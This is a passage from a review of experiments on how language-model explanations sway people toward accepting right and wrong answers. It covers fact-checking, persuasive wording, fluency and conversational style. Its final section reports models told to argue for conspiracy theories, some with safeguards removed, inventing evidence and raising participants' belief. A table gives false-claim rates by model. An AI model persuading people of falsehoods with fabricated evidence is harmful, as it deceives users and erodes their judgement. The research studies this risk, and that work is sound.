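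Even if the contradictions caused the whole difference, they seem to have done little more than cancel the explanations' persuasive effect. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers whose own explanations contradicted them, even though each contradiction was in a passage of fewer than 180 words that needed no special knowledge. That rate is not measurably different from the 73.2% among people who saw no explanation (averaged over replies with and without sources).

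### Neutral and persuasive wording

If explanations work by persuading people, more persuasive ones should raise acceptance further. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people. Each participant read short descriptions of 20 people and judged either whether each student would pass a course or whether each adult earned more than a certain income. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a prediction for each case and was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

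The researchers preregistered three predictions: more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often, make them less accurate, and weaken the link between their confidence and their accuracy. The results supported only part of the first prediction. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none (p = 0.03). Somewhat persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect (p just under 0.09), and extremely persuasive ones did not raise acceptance further. Neither accuracy nor the link between confidence and accuracy differed significantly between the groups.

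An ordinary explanation was enough to raise acceptance, and more forceful persuasion did not raise it further. The researchers found exaggerated and manipulative language in the extreme versions, which may have put readers off. In an exploratory analysis, people also took much longer to decide after reading these versions. The experiment therefore can't show whether subtler persuasion would have raised acceptance further.

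It might seem odd that people followed a fairly good AI more often and were no more accurate. In a task with two possible answers, the change in accuracy is

change in accuracy = p × (change in H) − (1 − p) × (change in F)

where p is the share of answers that the AI gets right. When p is 70%, accuracy stays exactly level only if wrong-answer acceptance rises 2.3 times as much as right-answer acceptance. Marusich and colleagues looked at the two separately in another exploratory analysis, and found that much of the extra acceptance did come from cases where the AI was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling when to follow it.

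That would be worse than step 4 predicts, because discrimination would have fallen. But accuracy may instead have risen by too little to detect. If H and F had both risen by five points, for example, accuracy would have gone up by two points, and an experiment with 80 people in each group could easily miss that. The preregistered results can't distinguish between these two possibilities, and the exploratory result needs repeating. So does the finding that fewer people beat the AI's accuracy when they read persuasive explanations (22.5% and 23.8% in the two groups) than when they saw only the prediction (30.0%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

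An earlier experiment, by a team that included three of the same researchers, had a similar overall result with an older type of explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people who had no AI, AI predictions alone, or AI predictions with explanations. The predictions tended to help, but adding explanations did not measurably improve accuracy.

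### What the studies show when pooled

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of several studies and found no effect on people's performance from adding explanations to an AI's predictions. It covered only nine articles, so it could have missed a small effect.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, repeated the analysis with 27 articles. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) Haag measured effects in standard deviations so that studies with different tasks could be compared. People who had an AI with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no AI, but only 0.09 better than people who had the AI without explanations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). Participants' accuracy on the beer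 reviews had a standard deviation of five or six percentage points, so 0.09 standard deviations is about half a point on that task.

Even this may overstate the benefit. Haag graded each study on how much flaws in its design or reporting might have distorted the result. The benefit of explanations over the AI alone averaged 0.28 in the studies with the most serious flaws and 0.05 in the soundest ones, which is not distinguishable from zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

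In both the pooled studies (0.52 versus 0.09) and the film experiments, most of an AI reply's effect on people's decisions came from the answer itself. But the film experiments used bad answers, which made people less accurate, while the pooled studies used mostly good ones, which made people more accurate.

Explanations could have a large effect on behaviour even if their average effect on accuracy is small. Haag pooled accuracy, not acceptance, and one can change without the other, as apparently happened with the beer reviews. The meta-analysis also covers older kinds of explanation, such as the features that most influenced a prediction, similar past cases, or the changes that would have reversed the result, so its estimate may not apply to paragraphs of argument from a language model.

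### How large and how general the effect is

In the studies that report acceptance of wrong answers with and without explanations, acceptance was modestly higher with them, by 4.6 and 8.7 points in Kim and colleagues' experiment and 3.8 points in Palod and colleagues'. In two studies of other kinds of explanation, the hotel-review experiment and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people followed wrong advice that contradicted them a little over two points more often when it came with an explanation. Most of these increases could individually be due to chance. But they are all in the same direction, as are the results for the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, so explanations probably do usually make people accept somewhat more wrong answers, though the book reviews show that they don't always.

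Kim and colleagues' participants accepted 78.2% of wrong answers even without an explanation or sources, and adding an explanation raised that by 4.6 percentage points. Removing explanations would therefore leave most of the problem in place. The same researchers also watched 16 people use ChatGPT freely to answer factual and mathematical questions. When its first answer was wrong, people ended up agreeing with it 9 times out of 13, and when it was right, 33 times out of 34. They were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the participants in the larger experiment, probably because the questions were less misleading and they could ask for more information.

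Acceptance of right answers often rises more than acceptance of wrong ones. It rose by 11.0 and 6.5 points in Kim and colleagues' experiment, 13.6 in Palod and colleagues', and 9.3 in the hotel-review experiment (counting only advice that contradicted people's first answer). This doesn't always mean better discrimination, because an acceptance rate already near 80% has less room to rise. Discrimination (d′) hardly changed in Kim and colleagues' data but rose from about 0.16 to 0.44 in Palod and colleagues'. Exploratory results from Marusich and colleagues suggest that it can also fall. So the evidence that explanations make people more ready to accept AI answers is fairly good, but the claim that explanations never improve discrimination is too strong.

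These results come from a narrow range of situations. The participants were mostly online workers whose only stake in the answers was a small payment, and no professionals judged questions in their own field. In the three main experiments that varied the explanation, people had to choose an answer even when they had no idea, so some of the responses counted as acceptance were guesses. If explanations mainly lead people who would have said "I don't know" to accept the AI's answer, experiments without an "I don't know" option would understate their effect.

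Kim and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues both took their language-model explanations from GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. Marusich and colleagues also generated explanations with newer models and found the texts broadly similar. They expect people would respond to them in much the same way, but did not test this. Participants also read fixed replies and could not argue with them, whereas a chatbot's user can ask why, object, or request the case for the other side. None of these experiments measured how explanations affect people's acceptance of answers in such a conversation.

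## Fact-checking with explanations that are convincingly wrong

Comparing an explanation with an answer alone shows what the explanation adds, but people checking a fact also need to know whether to read something else instead. Several experiments have compared AI explanations with Wikipedia passages or with fact-checks written by people. One of them also measured over a month how well participants judged news without the AI.

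### Five ways to check a hard claim

The two paragraphs about Neptune come from an experiment by Si and colleagues, who asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a collection whose contributors use Wikipedia to write claims meant to fool other people. The researchers kept only claims that could be checked only with at least two separate sentences from Wikipedia. People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time.

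The 80 people were in five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, averaging 188 words each, that a search program had picked. A third saw a one-sided explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) that included its verdict. A fourth saw a two-sided explanation, with ChatGPT's paragraph for the claim next to its paragraph against. The fifth saw both the Wikipedia paragraphs and the one-sided explanation, with citations linking the two.

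ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same ten paragraphs, and its verdict was right for 78.0% of the 200 claims in the pool, compared with 59.5% without the paragraphs. The search program retrieved all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, but ChatGPT still got about a fifth of those wrong. They made up about 32 of its 44 wrong verdicts, so a careful reader of the paragraphs could have found most of the errors.

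The table shows how often people judged a claim correctly when ChatGPT's verdict was right and when it was wrong. Since every claim is either true or false, the first column of figures is also how often people accepted right answers (H), and 100% minus the second is how often they accepted wrong ones (F). The last two columns give d′, which measures how well acceptance separates right answers from wrong ones, and c, which is lower when people accept answers more readily. Si and colleagues do not report d′ or c, so these figures come from applying the formulas to their group averages.

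| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its one-sided explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim, and worse than chance. This doesn't show in the overall averages, where people were right 74% of the time with one-sided explanations and 73% with Wikipedia passages. They took 1.01 minutes per claim with explanations and 2.53 with passages, so explanations gave about the same overall accuracy in 40% of the time. But people spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones,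 so there is no sign that the wrong ones made them pause.

Two-sided explanations raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT was wrong (p = 0.009), but lowered it from 87% to 73% when ChatGPT was right (p = 0.008). Si and colleagues write in their introduction that showing the passages alongside a one-sided explanation also significantly reduced over-reliance, but in their own test the rise in accuracy from 35% to 43% was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

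### Warier readers and better judges

People who read two-sided explanations were about as good at telling ChatGPT's right verdicts from its wrong ones as people who read one-sided explanations (d′ of 0.76 and 0.74), but they were less inclined to agree with it (c of −0.23, compared with −0.76). On these figures, they caught more of its errors because they agreed with it less often in general, so they also rejected more of its right verdicts.

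The values of c need careful interpretation here, because people who saw the claim alone, the passages or the two-sided explanation never saw ChatGPT's verdict. For them, H and F describe agreement with an answer they hadn't seen. Removing the verdict may explain much of the effect that seems to come from the two-sided text. An experiment that showed people the verdict together with arguments on both sides could separate the two effects.

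The groups that saw Wikipedia passages had the highest d′, as we would expect if outside evidence helps people find mistakes in an explanation. But each group made only about 70 judgements on claims that ChatGPT got wrong. Judging by the spread between participants, each d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.2, so the differences between the four kinds of help could easily be due to chance. The evidence for changes in readiness to accept is stronger.

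Readers also had a higher d′ with one-sided explanations than with the claim alone (0.74 versus 0.25), so some of them probably got something useful from the text. But there was no answer-only condition, so we can't tell how much the explanation itself contributed. A bare "false" from ChatGPT might have swayed people almost as much.

As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the kind of help that gives the highest average accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with passages, one-sided explanations raised people's accuracy by 8 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 when ChatGPT was wrong. If people's behaviour stayed the same, one-sided explanations would give the higher average only with an AI that was right more than about 70% of the time. Compared with two-sided explanations, they raised accuracy by 14 points and lowered it by 21, which puts the threshold at 60%.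 GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time, above both thresholds.

If the AI were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would judge 84% of claims correctly with one-sided explanations, 78% with passages and 72% with two-sided explanations. If all mistakes are equally bad, that strongly favours one-sided explanations. In 1,000 claims, people reading one-sided explanations instead of passages would judge 76 more correctly where the AI was right, and about 10 fewer where it was wrong. Passages would be the better choice only if being misled by the AI did about eight times as much harm as wrongly rejecting its verdict, which is quite possible in medicine or law.

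These projections assume that a better model's errors would be as easy to spot as GPT-3.5's, which is doubtful. A model that rarely contradicts itself would give readers fewer clues when it was wrong.

Combining the passages with the explanation worked better than Si and colleagues suggest. They call the combination redundant because it was not significantly better than either part alone and took 2.7 minutes per claim. In their group averages, though, it matched the explanation alone when ChatGPT was right and did somewhat better when ChatGPT was wrong, for an overall accuracy of about 77%. With 16 people per group, a true advantage of that size would usually not reach significance. The combination is still slow, and most of its benefit comes from the passages.

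### The verdict and the reasons for it

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison that Si and colleagues left out. In the study, 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI labelled the headline true or false, and participants could then revise their rating. About half of the labels were wrong. Of the participants, 289 saw only the label, and the other 300 also saw a short explanation by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model.

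The researchers call an explanation "deceptive" if it supports the wrong label, whether or not there was any intent to deceive. They gave GPT-3 a headline and "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", and it completed the sentence. They generated several explanations for each label, ranked them by how relevant and unrepetitive they were, and used the best, so participants read more polished text than GPT-3 usually produced.

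Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these shifts by another 0.32 and 0.72 points, so the label alone produced about 70% of the total in both cases. If ChatGPT's verdicts affected Si and colleagues' participants similarly, most of the harm from its wrong explanations came from the words "the claim is false" rather than the argument that followed.

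These estimates probably compare wrong labels with correct ones, not with people's own first ratings. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that wrong explanations reduced accuracy by 14 percentage points compared with ratings before any feedback. Shifts of 1.03 and 2.44 points on a five-point scale would suggest a much larger loss if they were measured from those first ratings. If correct labels are the baseline, part of the extra 0.32 points may come from explanations that made correct labels more persuasive too. The explanations would then have made people follow the AI more closely whether it was right or wrong, as expected from step 4 of the argument against relying on explanations.

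In the earlier paper, about 600 people also judged trivia statements instead of headlines. Wrong labels moved them by 1.19 points on false statements and 2.57 on true ones, more than they moved the people judging headlines, but explanations had no significant further effect. Danry and colleagues suggest that people care less about trivia and so need less persuading. Explanations may also have had little room to add anything when a label had already moved someone by two and a half points.

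The trivia material had at least one mistake. In one example, the paper labels "the black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is painted bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are in fact orange. One bad item wouldn't change the averages much, but it is a reason to put more weight on the results for the headlines.

Both papers' titles refer to the finding that explanations for wrong labels changed people's ratings more than explanations for correct ones. The difference was 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones, and the researchers had not preregistered the comparison. They suggest the reason is that false accounts are more novel or more emotional. Another possibility is that people's first ratings already leaned the right way, so correct explanations mostly confirmed what they thought and wrong ones had more room to change their ratings.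 The result therefore doesn't establish that the wrong explanations were better arguments, but it does fit step 3, which requires only that they be about as convincing as the right ones.

### Catching the mistake in the text

Si and colleagues asked people to explain in writing how they reached each judgement. Those who accepted ChatGPT's answer often wrote that its explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted from the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic. These participants described step 2 of the argument, that people judge an answer by its explanation.

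When people with a one-sided explanation correctly rejected its verdict, the most common reason (40.7%) was that the text contradicted itself. One claim, in deliberately odd wording, was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One participant noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. People rejected only 35% of the wrong verdicts, so they rejected about one wrong verdict in seven because of a contradiction.

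People who also had the passages relied on them for 63.5% of their correct rejections, and on contradictions for 15.9%. The passages could also expose errors in paragraphs that didn't contradict themselves. For the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, ChatGPT wrote a supporting paragraph that ranked him third with 2,326 wins and a refuting paragraph that ranked him fifth with the same number. A reader would have to check the record to find out which ranking is right.

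Readers of two-sided explanations most often chose the side that seemed stronger (41.8%). In another 26.9% of cases, both sides supported the same answer. For example, one false claim was that the only verified original sled prop from *Citizen Kane* had sold for over a hundred thousand dollars, and a participant noticed that even the paragraph defending it mentioned more than one sled. Sometimes ChatGPT argued for the same verdict twice despite being instructed to argue both sides, which gave readers a strong hint. Readers got this help because the model failed to argue convincingly for a falsehood, so they would not get it from a model that could argue either side well.

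People also had poor reasons for rejecting right verdicts. With one-sided explanations, 46.4% of these mistakes came from personal knowledge or guesswork. One person who had toured Alcatraz thought they remembered hearing about a music room where well-behaved inmates could play, so they rejected the correct verdict that a claim about it was false. But 25.0% of the mistakes came from explanations that reached the right verdict by wrong or weak reasoning. Readers who noticed the bad argument rejected a correct answer because they were reading carefully.

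Danry and colleagues sorted their explanations into logically valid ones, which would establish the label if they were true, and invalid ones, which would not. One invalid explanation supported the false headline that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" by describing a bus tour for a campaign with a different name. Invalid explanations for calling a false headline true raised belief in it by 0.35 points less than valid ones did (p = 0.02). The researchers conclude that teaching people to spot bad logic could protect them.

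The protection did not extend to true headlines, where the estimate was −0.31 points and could be chance. An explanation that wrongly calls a true headline false is effective when it lowers belief, so the negative estimate means that invalid arguments against true headlines were, if anything, slightly more effective than valid ones.

A more basic difficulty is that explanations for correct labels also contained bad logic. For the true headline that President Biden had visited American troops in Poland, GPT-3's correct explanation was that he was in Poland in March, which doesn't prove that he met any troops. Its wrong explanation was that he had never visited troops there, which counts as valid because it would settle the question if it were true. Danry and colleagues had removed explanations at random until valid and invalid ones were about equally common for correct and wrong labels. Someone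 who accepted every valid explanation and rejected every invalid one would therefore have scored about 50%.

Outside the laboratory, a bad argument may well be a sign of a wrong answer. Si and colleagues' participants found contradictions useful, but how useful they are depends on how much more often they accompany wrong answers than right ones. Danry and colleagues' experiment can't show this, because they set the proportions themselves. It shows that some readers respond to faulty logic, but not that doing so would make them better judges.

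Few personal qualities seemed to help. People who did well on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers were not measurably less affected by wrong labels or wrong explanations. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a wrong explanation (0.18 points, p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues attributed this to overconfidence, but they did not test participants' knowledge.

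### AI fact-checks of political headlines

An AI that checks headlines on social media would have to be right about breaking news and be believed. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested both in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, using 2,159 Americans and 40 real political headlines, half of them true. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. Some saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's fact-check below each one, and some could click to see it.

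The researchers generated each fact-check by telling ChatGPT that they had seen the headline's claim that day and asking whether it was likely to be true. ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain answers about the other two. It labeled only three of the true headlines true, labeled four false, and gave uncertain answers about the other 13. The researchers think this may be because the true headlines were more recent, so the events were less likely to appear in the model's training data.

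DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who always saw ChatGPT's fact-checks than among people who saw none, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.0 points lower to 0.9 points higher. Among people who could choose whether to see them, it was almost the same as among people who saw none. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that the fact-checks would have an effect, but they detected no average effect.

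The results by type of verdict are exploratory, but they show where harm occurred. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.8 points, whereas its 18 correct verdicts on false headlines did not significantly reduce belief in them. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9.1 points, but this figure comes from only two headlines.

One reason may be that people already doubted the false headlines. Human-written fact-checks hardly changed belief in false headlines either. They raised discernment by 18.1 points, almost entirely by increasing belief in true headlines (up 15.6 points).

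This comparison mainly shows that accurate and definite fact-checks help more than ones that are often unsure and sometimes wrong. It doesn't show that people trust human fact-checkers more than AI, because the people who saw the human fact-checks weren't told who had written them. Those fact-checks also opened with a clear verdict, commented on the publisher's reputation and were always right, whereas ChatGPT gave a correct verdict on only 21 of the 40 headlines. The researchers also collected the human fact-check data in 2024, a year after the rest.

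When people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, those who looked were 29 points more likely than those who didn't to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. The fact-checks probably didn't cause this, since people decided for themselves whether to look. Those inclined to believe a headline may be more likely to open the fact-check, perhaps hoping for confirmation, and then ignore a reply they don't like.

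DeVerna and colleagues did not test ChatGPT's verdicts without the surrounding text, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the verdict either. DeVerna also acknowledged in PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* that the model is out of date. A chatbot that searches the web would usually not have the same reason to be unsure about recent news. In later work that DeVerna co-authored, described in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the most promising way to improve chatbots' fact-checks was to give them a database of selected evidence. With better verdicts, people would see fewer wrong explanations, but the remaining ones would be no easier to reject.

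Platforms have also tried paying ordinary people to assess misinformation. In *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2024) had such workers judge statements with and without a language model's labels and explanations. When they saw the model's output, the workers tended to overestimate how truthful statements were, and wrong labels misled them. But they reported lower confidence when they made mistakes by relying on the model.

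That last finding suggests that some people accept a wrong answer while still doubting it. Si and colleagues' data only partly support this. People who read ChatGPT's explanations, whether one-sided or two-sided, were less confident than people who read passages, both when they were right and when they were wrong. Even their wrong judgements had an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with a wrong AI were far more confident than people without it. If people are reliably less confident when they are wrong, a fact-checking service could send the doubtful cases to a second person, even if the first person accepted the AI's answer.

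### Judging news once the AI is gone

An AI's explanations may persuade people of the right answer without teaching them to find it themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 67 people over four weeks. They judged whether headline-image pairs were real news or AI-generated fakes. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, they judged four pairs alone, discussed the same four with a chatbot and judged them again, then judged four new pairs alone.

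The chatbot used GPT-4o and web search, and was instructed to persuade people of the correct answer. It could exchange up to nine messages with them about each pair. People changed their first judgement in 81% of conversations when it was wrong and kept it in 99% when it was right. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who saw the AI's verdict with highlighted words switched to correct advice only 39% of the time. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but a chatbot that replies to objections and cites evidence seems much harder to resist than a fixed explanation.

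Accuracy rose by an average of 21 points when people had the chatbot's help. However, the researchers had removed the six items (out of 55) that their system got wrong, so the study measures only how readily people accept right answers, not whether they would have caught a wrong one. Participants who came to trust the chatbot were being sensible, because it was correct on every remaining item.

More worryingly, when people judged new pairs alone at the end of each session, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first (p < 0.001). Almost all of the decline was in judging fake news. Rani and colleagues argue that people may have relied on the AI to scrutinize the news and become less vigilant themselves.

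But their evidence for a loss of skill is weak. If people had lost the ability to spot fakes, they should also have done worse at the start of the last session, before they used the chatbot. Accuracy there was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first session, which could be chance (95% confidence interval from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 higher). The larger drop appeared only after people had spent most of a 40-minute session on the task, so it might be due to tiredness or boredom, or to items in the last session that happened to be harder. A comparison group that did all three sessions without a chatbot would help to separate these explanations, but the researchers acknowledge that they had none.

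The study better supports a more modest conclusion, that a month of persuasive and correct explanations did not make people measurably better at judging news on their own. Some participants thought they had improved. The researchers classified 27% of participants as starting out sceptical and coming to credit the chatbot with teaching them. One complained in the first session that it didn't cite its sources, and by the last session said it had taught them to cross-check several credible ones.

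The chatbot's conversational style may matter. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to do better on fakes afterwards (a correlation of 0.29, p = 0.047), though slightly worse while it was helping them. Rani and colleagues tested many such correlations, and one this weak would be likely to turn up by chance. A proper test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks questions or one that argues, and include some items on which the chatbot is wrong.

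## Why a wrong explanation can convince as well as a right one

Many of Si and colleagues' participants accepted wrong verdicts because the explanations looked convincing, as we would expect from step 2 of the argument. Kim and colleagues' participants rated explanations for right and wrong answers almost equally good, as we would expect from step 3. But neither result shows what made the wrong explanations convincing. Readers might have responded to the reasons in the text or to its style: its fluency (how easily it reads), length, confident tone or conversational manner. A chatbot's reply often has all of these, so to separate their effects, researchers have to vary one and keep the facts the same.

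### Easy reading and judged truth

In 1999, Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false factual statements on a white background and asked them to judge which were true. Some statements were in black and easy to read, and others were in yellow and hard to read. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, people judged the yellow statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the black ones more often than that, whether or not they were true. So easier reading made people more likely to accept a statement without helping them tell true from false.

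Repetition has a similar effect. In a meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues, cited in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, people rated statements they had seen before as truer than new ones, by about half a standard deviation. The most common explanation, according to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, is that people have learned from experience that information they can process easily tends to be true, so they treat ease as a sign of truth.

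Treating ease of reading as a sign of truth is sensible if false statements are usually less familiar or more awkwardly worded than true ones. It works badly with a language model, which can write equally smooth prose for either side of a question. However, the experiments used single statements with no reasons attached, and letter colour is a poor stand-in for prose style. They show that ease of reading can affect whether people judge a statement to be true, but not how much it matters when people read a paragraph of argument.

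### Explanations that explain nothing

Some explanations persuade people even though they give no real reason. In a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, a stranger asked to go first at a photocopier. When the stranger had only a few pages, people agreed more often if the stranger added "because I have to make copies", which the request already implied. This worked about as well as a real reason. When the stranger had many pages, it worked no better than giving no reason, so people seem to have paid more attention when agreeing meant a longer wait.

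Weisberg and colleagues (2008) tested whether empty content makes written explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying. As *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* recounts, good explanations gave a mechanism and bad ones merely restated the finding. Half of each kind also mentioned the brain in a way that added nothing. *Idea Technology and Ideology* reports that non-experts gave higher ratings to explanations with the irrelevant neuroscience, especially when the explanation was bad. Experts thought the neuroscience made the good explanations worse.

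In another experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, people compared a good explanation directly with a circular one. They usually picked the good one, but not when only the circular one included an irrelevant mention of the brain. Any reference to the brain had this effect, even without technical jargon.

McCabe and Castel found that pictures of brains made scientific claims more convincing, but *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists two reviews and several other studies that failed to replicate this. Those failures concern pictures rather than text, but they are a reason not to assume that anything that looks scientific will persuade people.

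People also prefer explanations that are longer, that list more causes, or that add an empty label for what they are supposed to explain, according to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Preferring a longer explanation is sometimes reasonable, because it can contain more to check. But a language model can add length very easily, whereas a person who writes three detailed paragraphs has usually had to learn something about the subject first.

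### Fluent and conversational chatbots

Marianna de Sa Siqueira and colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands varied a chatbot's style and accuracy separately, according to *Wygadany chatbot łatwo wciska kit* (2026), a Polish news report from Nauka w Polsce. Each participant read one of four versions of a chat about *The Lord of the Rings*. The chatbot wrote flowing, natural sentences in two versions and short, matter-of-fact replies in the other two. In each style, one version was correct and the other contained made-up facts.

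The fluent and correct chatbot got the highest ratings. People rated the fluent chatbot with false facts just as intelligent and pleasant as the terse one with correct facts. So accuracy raised ratings, but fluency made up for the lack of it. About 80% of participants noticed no errors, even though the researchers had selected people who knew the basics of *The Lord of the Rings*.

That 80% doesn't by itself show that fluency hid the errors, because people may have missed just as many in the terse version. Someone who has forgotten a detail of the plot can't catch a mistake about it, however the answer is written. The fluent and terse versions also differed in length and in how human they sounded, so the higher ratings may not be due to fluency alone. And people rated the chatbot as a whole instead of deciding whether to accept each answer.

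In a preregistered experiment with 477 people, Liao and Sundar found that people rated false health information as more credible when an AI assistant gave it in a more conversational style. Participants thought they were helping to test a new health assistant, and each sent it one question from a prepared set. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, gives one example of the false information, a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

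Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* attributes the effect of the conversational style to its suppressing a common belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. On this account, people trust the advice more because its source seems less like a machine, not because the text is easier to read, as in the explanation for black and yellow letters. Because every reply was false, the experiment can't show whether the style would have raised trust in good advice by the same amount. If it did, the style would have made people more ready to accept advice without changing their ability to tell good advice from bad.

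Liao and Sundar also varied whether people could check the reply. Some people had no way to check, and some saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that looked for supporting evidence, which they either could click or had to click before going on. The icon did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. When clicking was optional, nearly half did, but they may already have been more sceptical, so the group that had to click gives better evidence that checking itself lowered trust. Because the advice was always false, the experiment can't show whether people would have used the button to confirm good advice or simply become warier.

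In an experiment with a difficult quiz, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found that people were less susceptible to a chatbot's false answers when it was polite. This needn't conflict with the result on chatty health advice, because both the style and the task were different. Together, though, the two results make it risky to generalise from one friendly style to another.

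### Skimming the argument or believing it

A reader may accept a wrong answer because they skimmed the explanation and took its smooth, confident prose as a sign that the AI knew the answer. Or they may have followed the argument carefully and believed a false premise. More careful reading could help the first reader but would do little for the second, who needs a fact from outside the text.

People do more than skim explanations, since the quality of the reasoning makes some difference even when the style stays the same. In Weisberg and colleagues' direct comparisons, people usually preferred a real mechanism to a circular explanation. Contradictions in Kim and colleagues' explanations, and invalid logic in some of Danry and colleagues', also seemed to make them less convincing. The effect of style is also limited. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, extremely persuasive wording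 did not raise acceptance above the level for neutral wording.

Most of Kim and colleagues' participants accepted a wrong answer despite a contradiction within one short paragraph. People who followed every argument carefully would almost always have recognized from the contradiction that the answer was wrong. Irrelevant neuroscience and a chatty manner would not affect such readers either, since neither is a reason to believe the answer.

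Many people probably check what is easy to check and trust the rest. They notice whether a text is on topic, sounds competent and roughly holds together, and some notice contradictions. They rarely check whether a date or statistic is real, because they can't do so from the text alone. A language model's explanation can therefore pass all the easy checks even though its central fact is made up.

An experiment could test whether an explanation's style or its argument does more to persuade people. Researchers could rewrite the same explanations in clumsy prose of the same length and, separately, replace a true premise with a false one that readers couldn't recognise as false. If acceptance depended mainly on style, only the clumsy prose would lower it much. If people followed the argument, clumsy prose would matter less, and a false premise would persuade them as well as a true one. The experiments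 on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues come close to the false-premise part of this test.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model that argued for a theory was nearly always arguing for a false conclusion.

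One participant began with a belief of 49 that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, and this rose to 99. In a second conversation, the model corrected the false claims, and the participant's belief fell to 10.

The table shows the average change in belief. The last column gives the share of the model's claims the fact-check rated false when the model argued for the theory.

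| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

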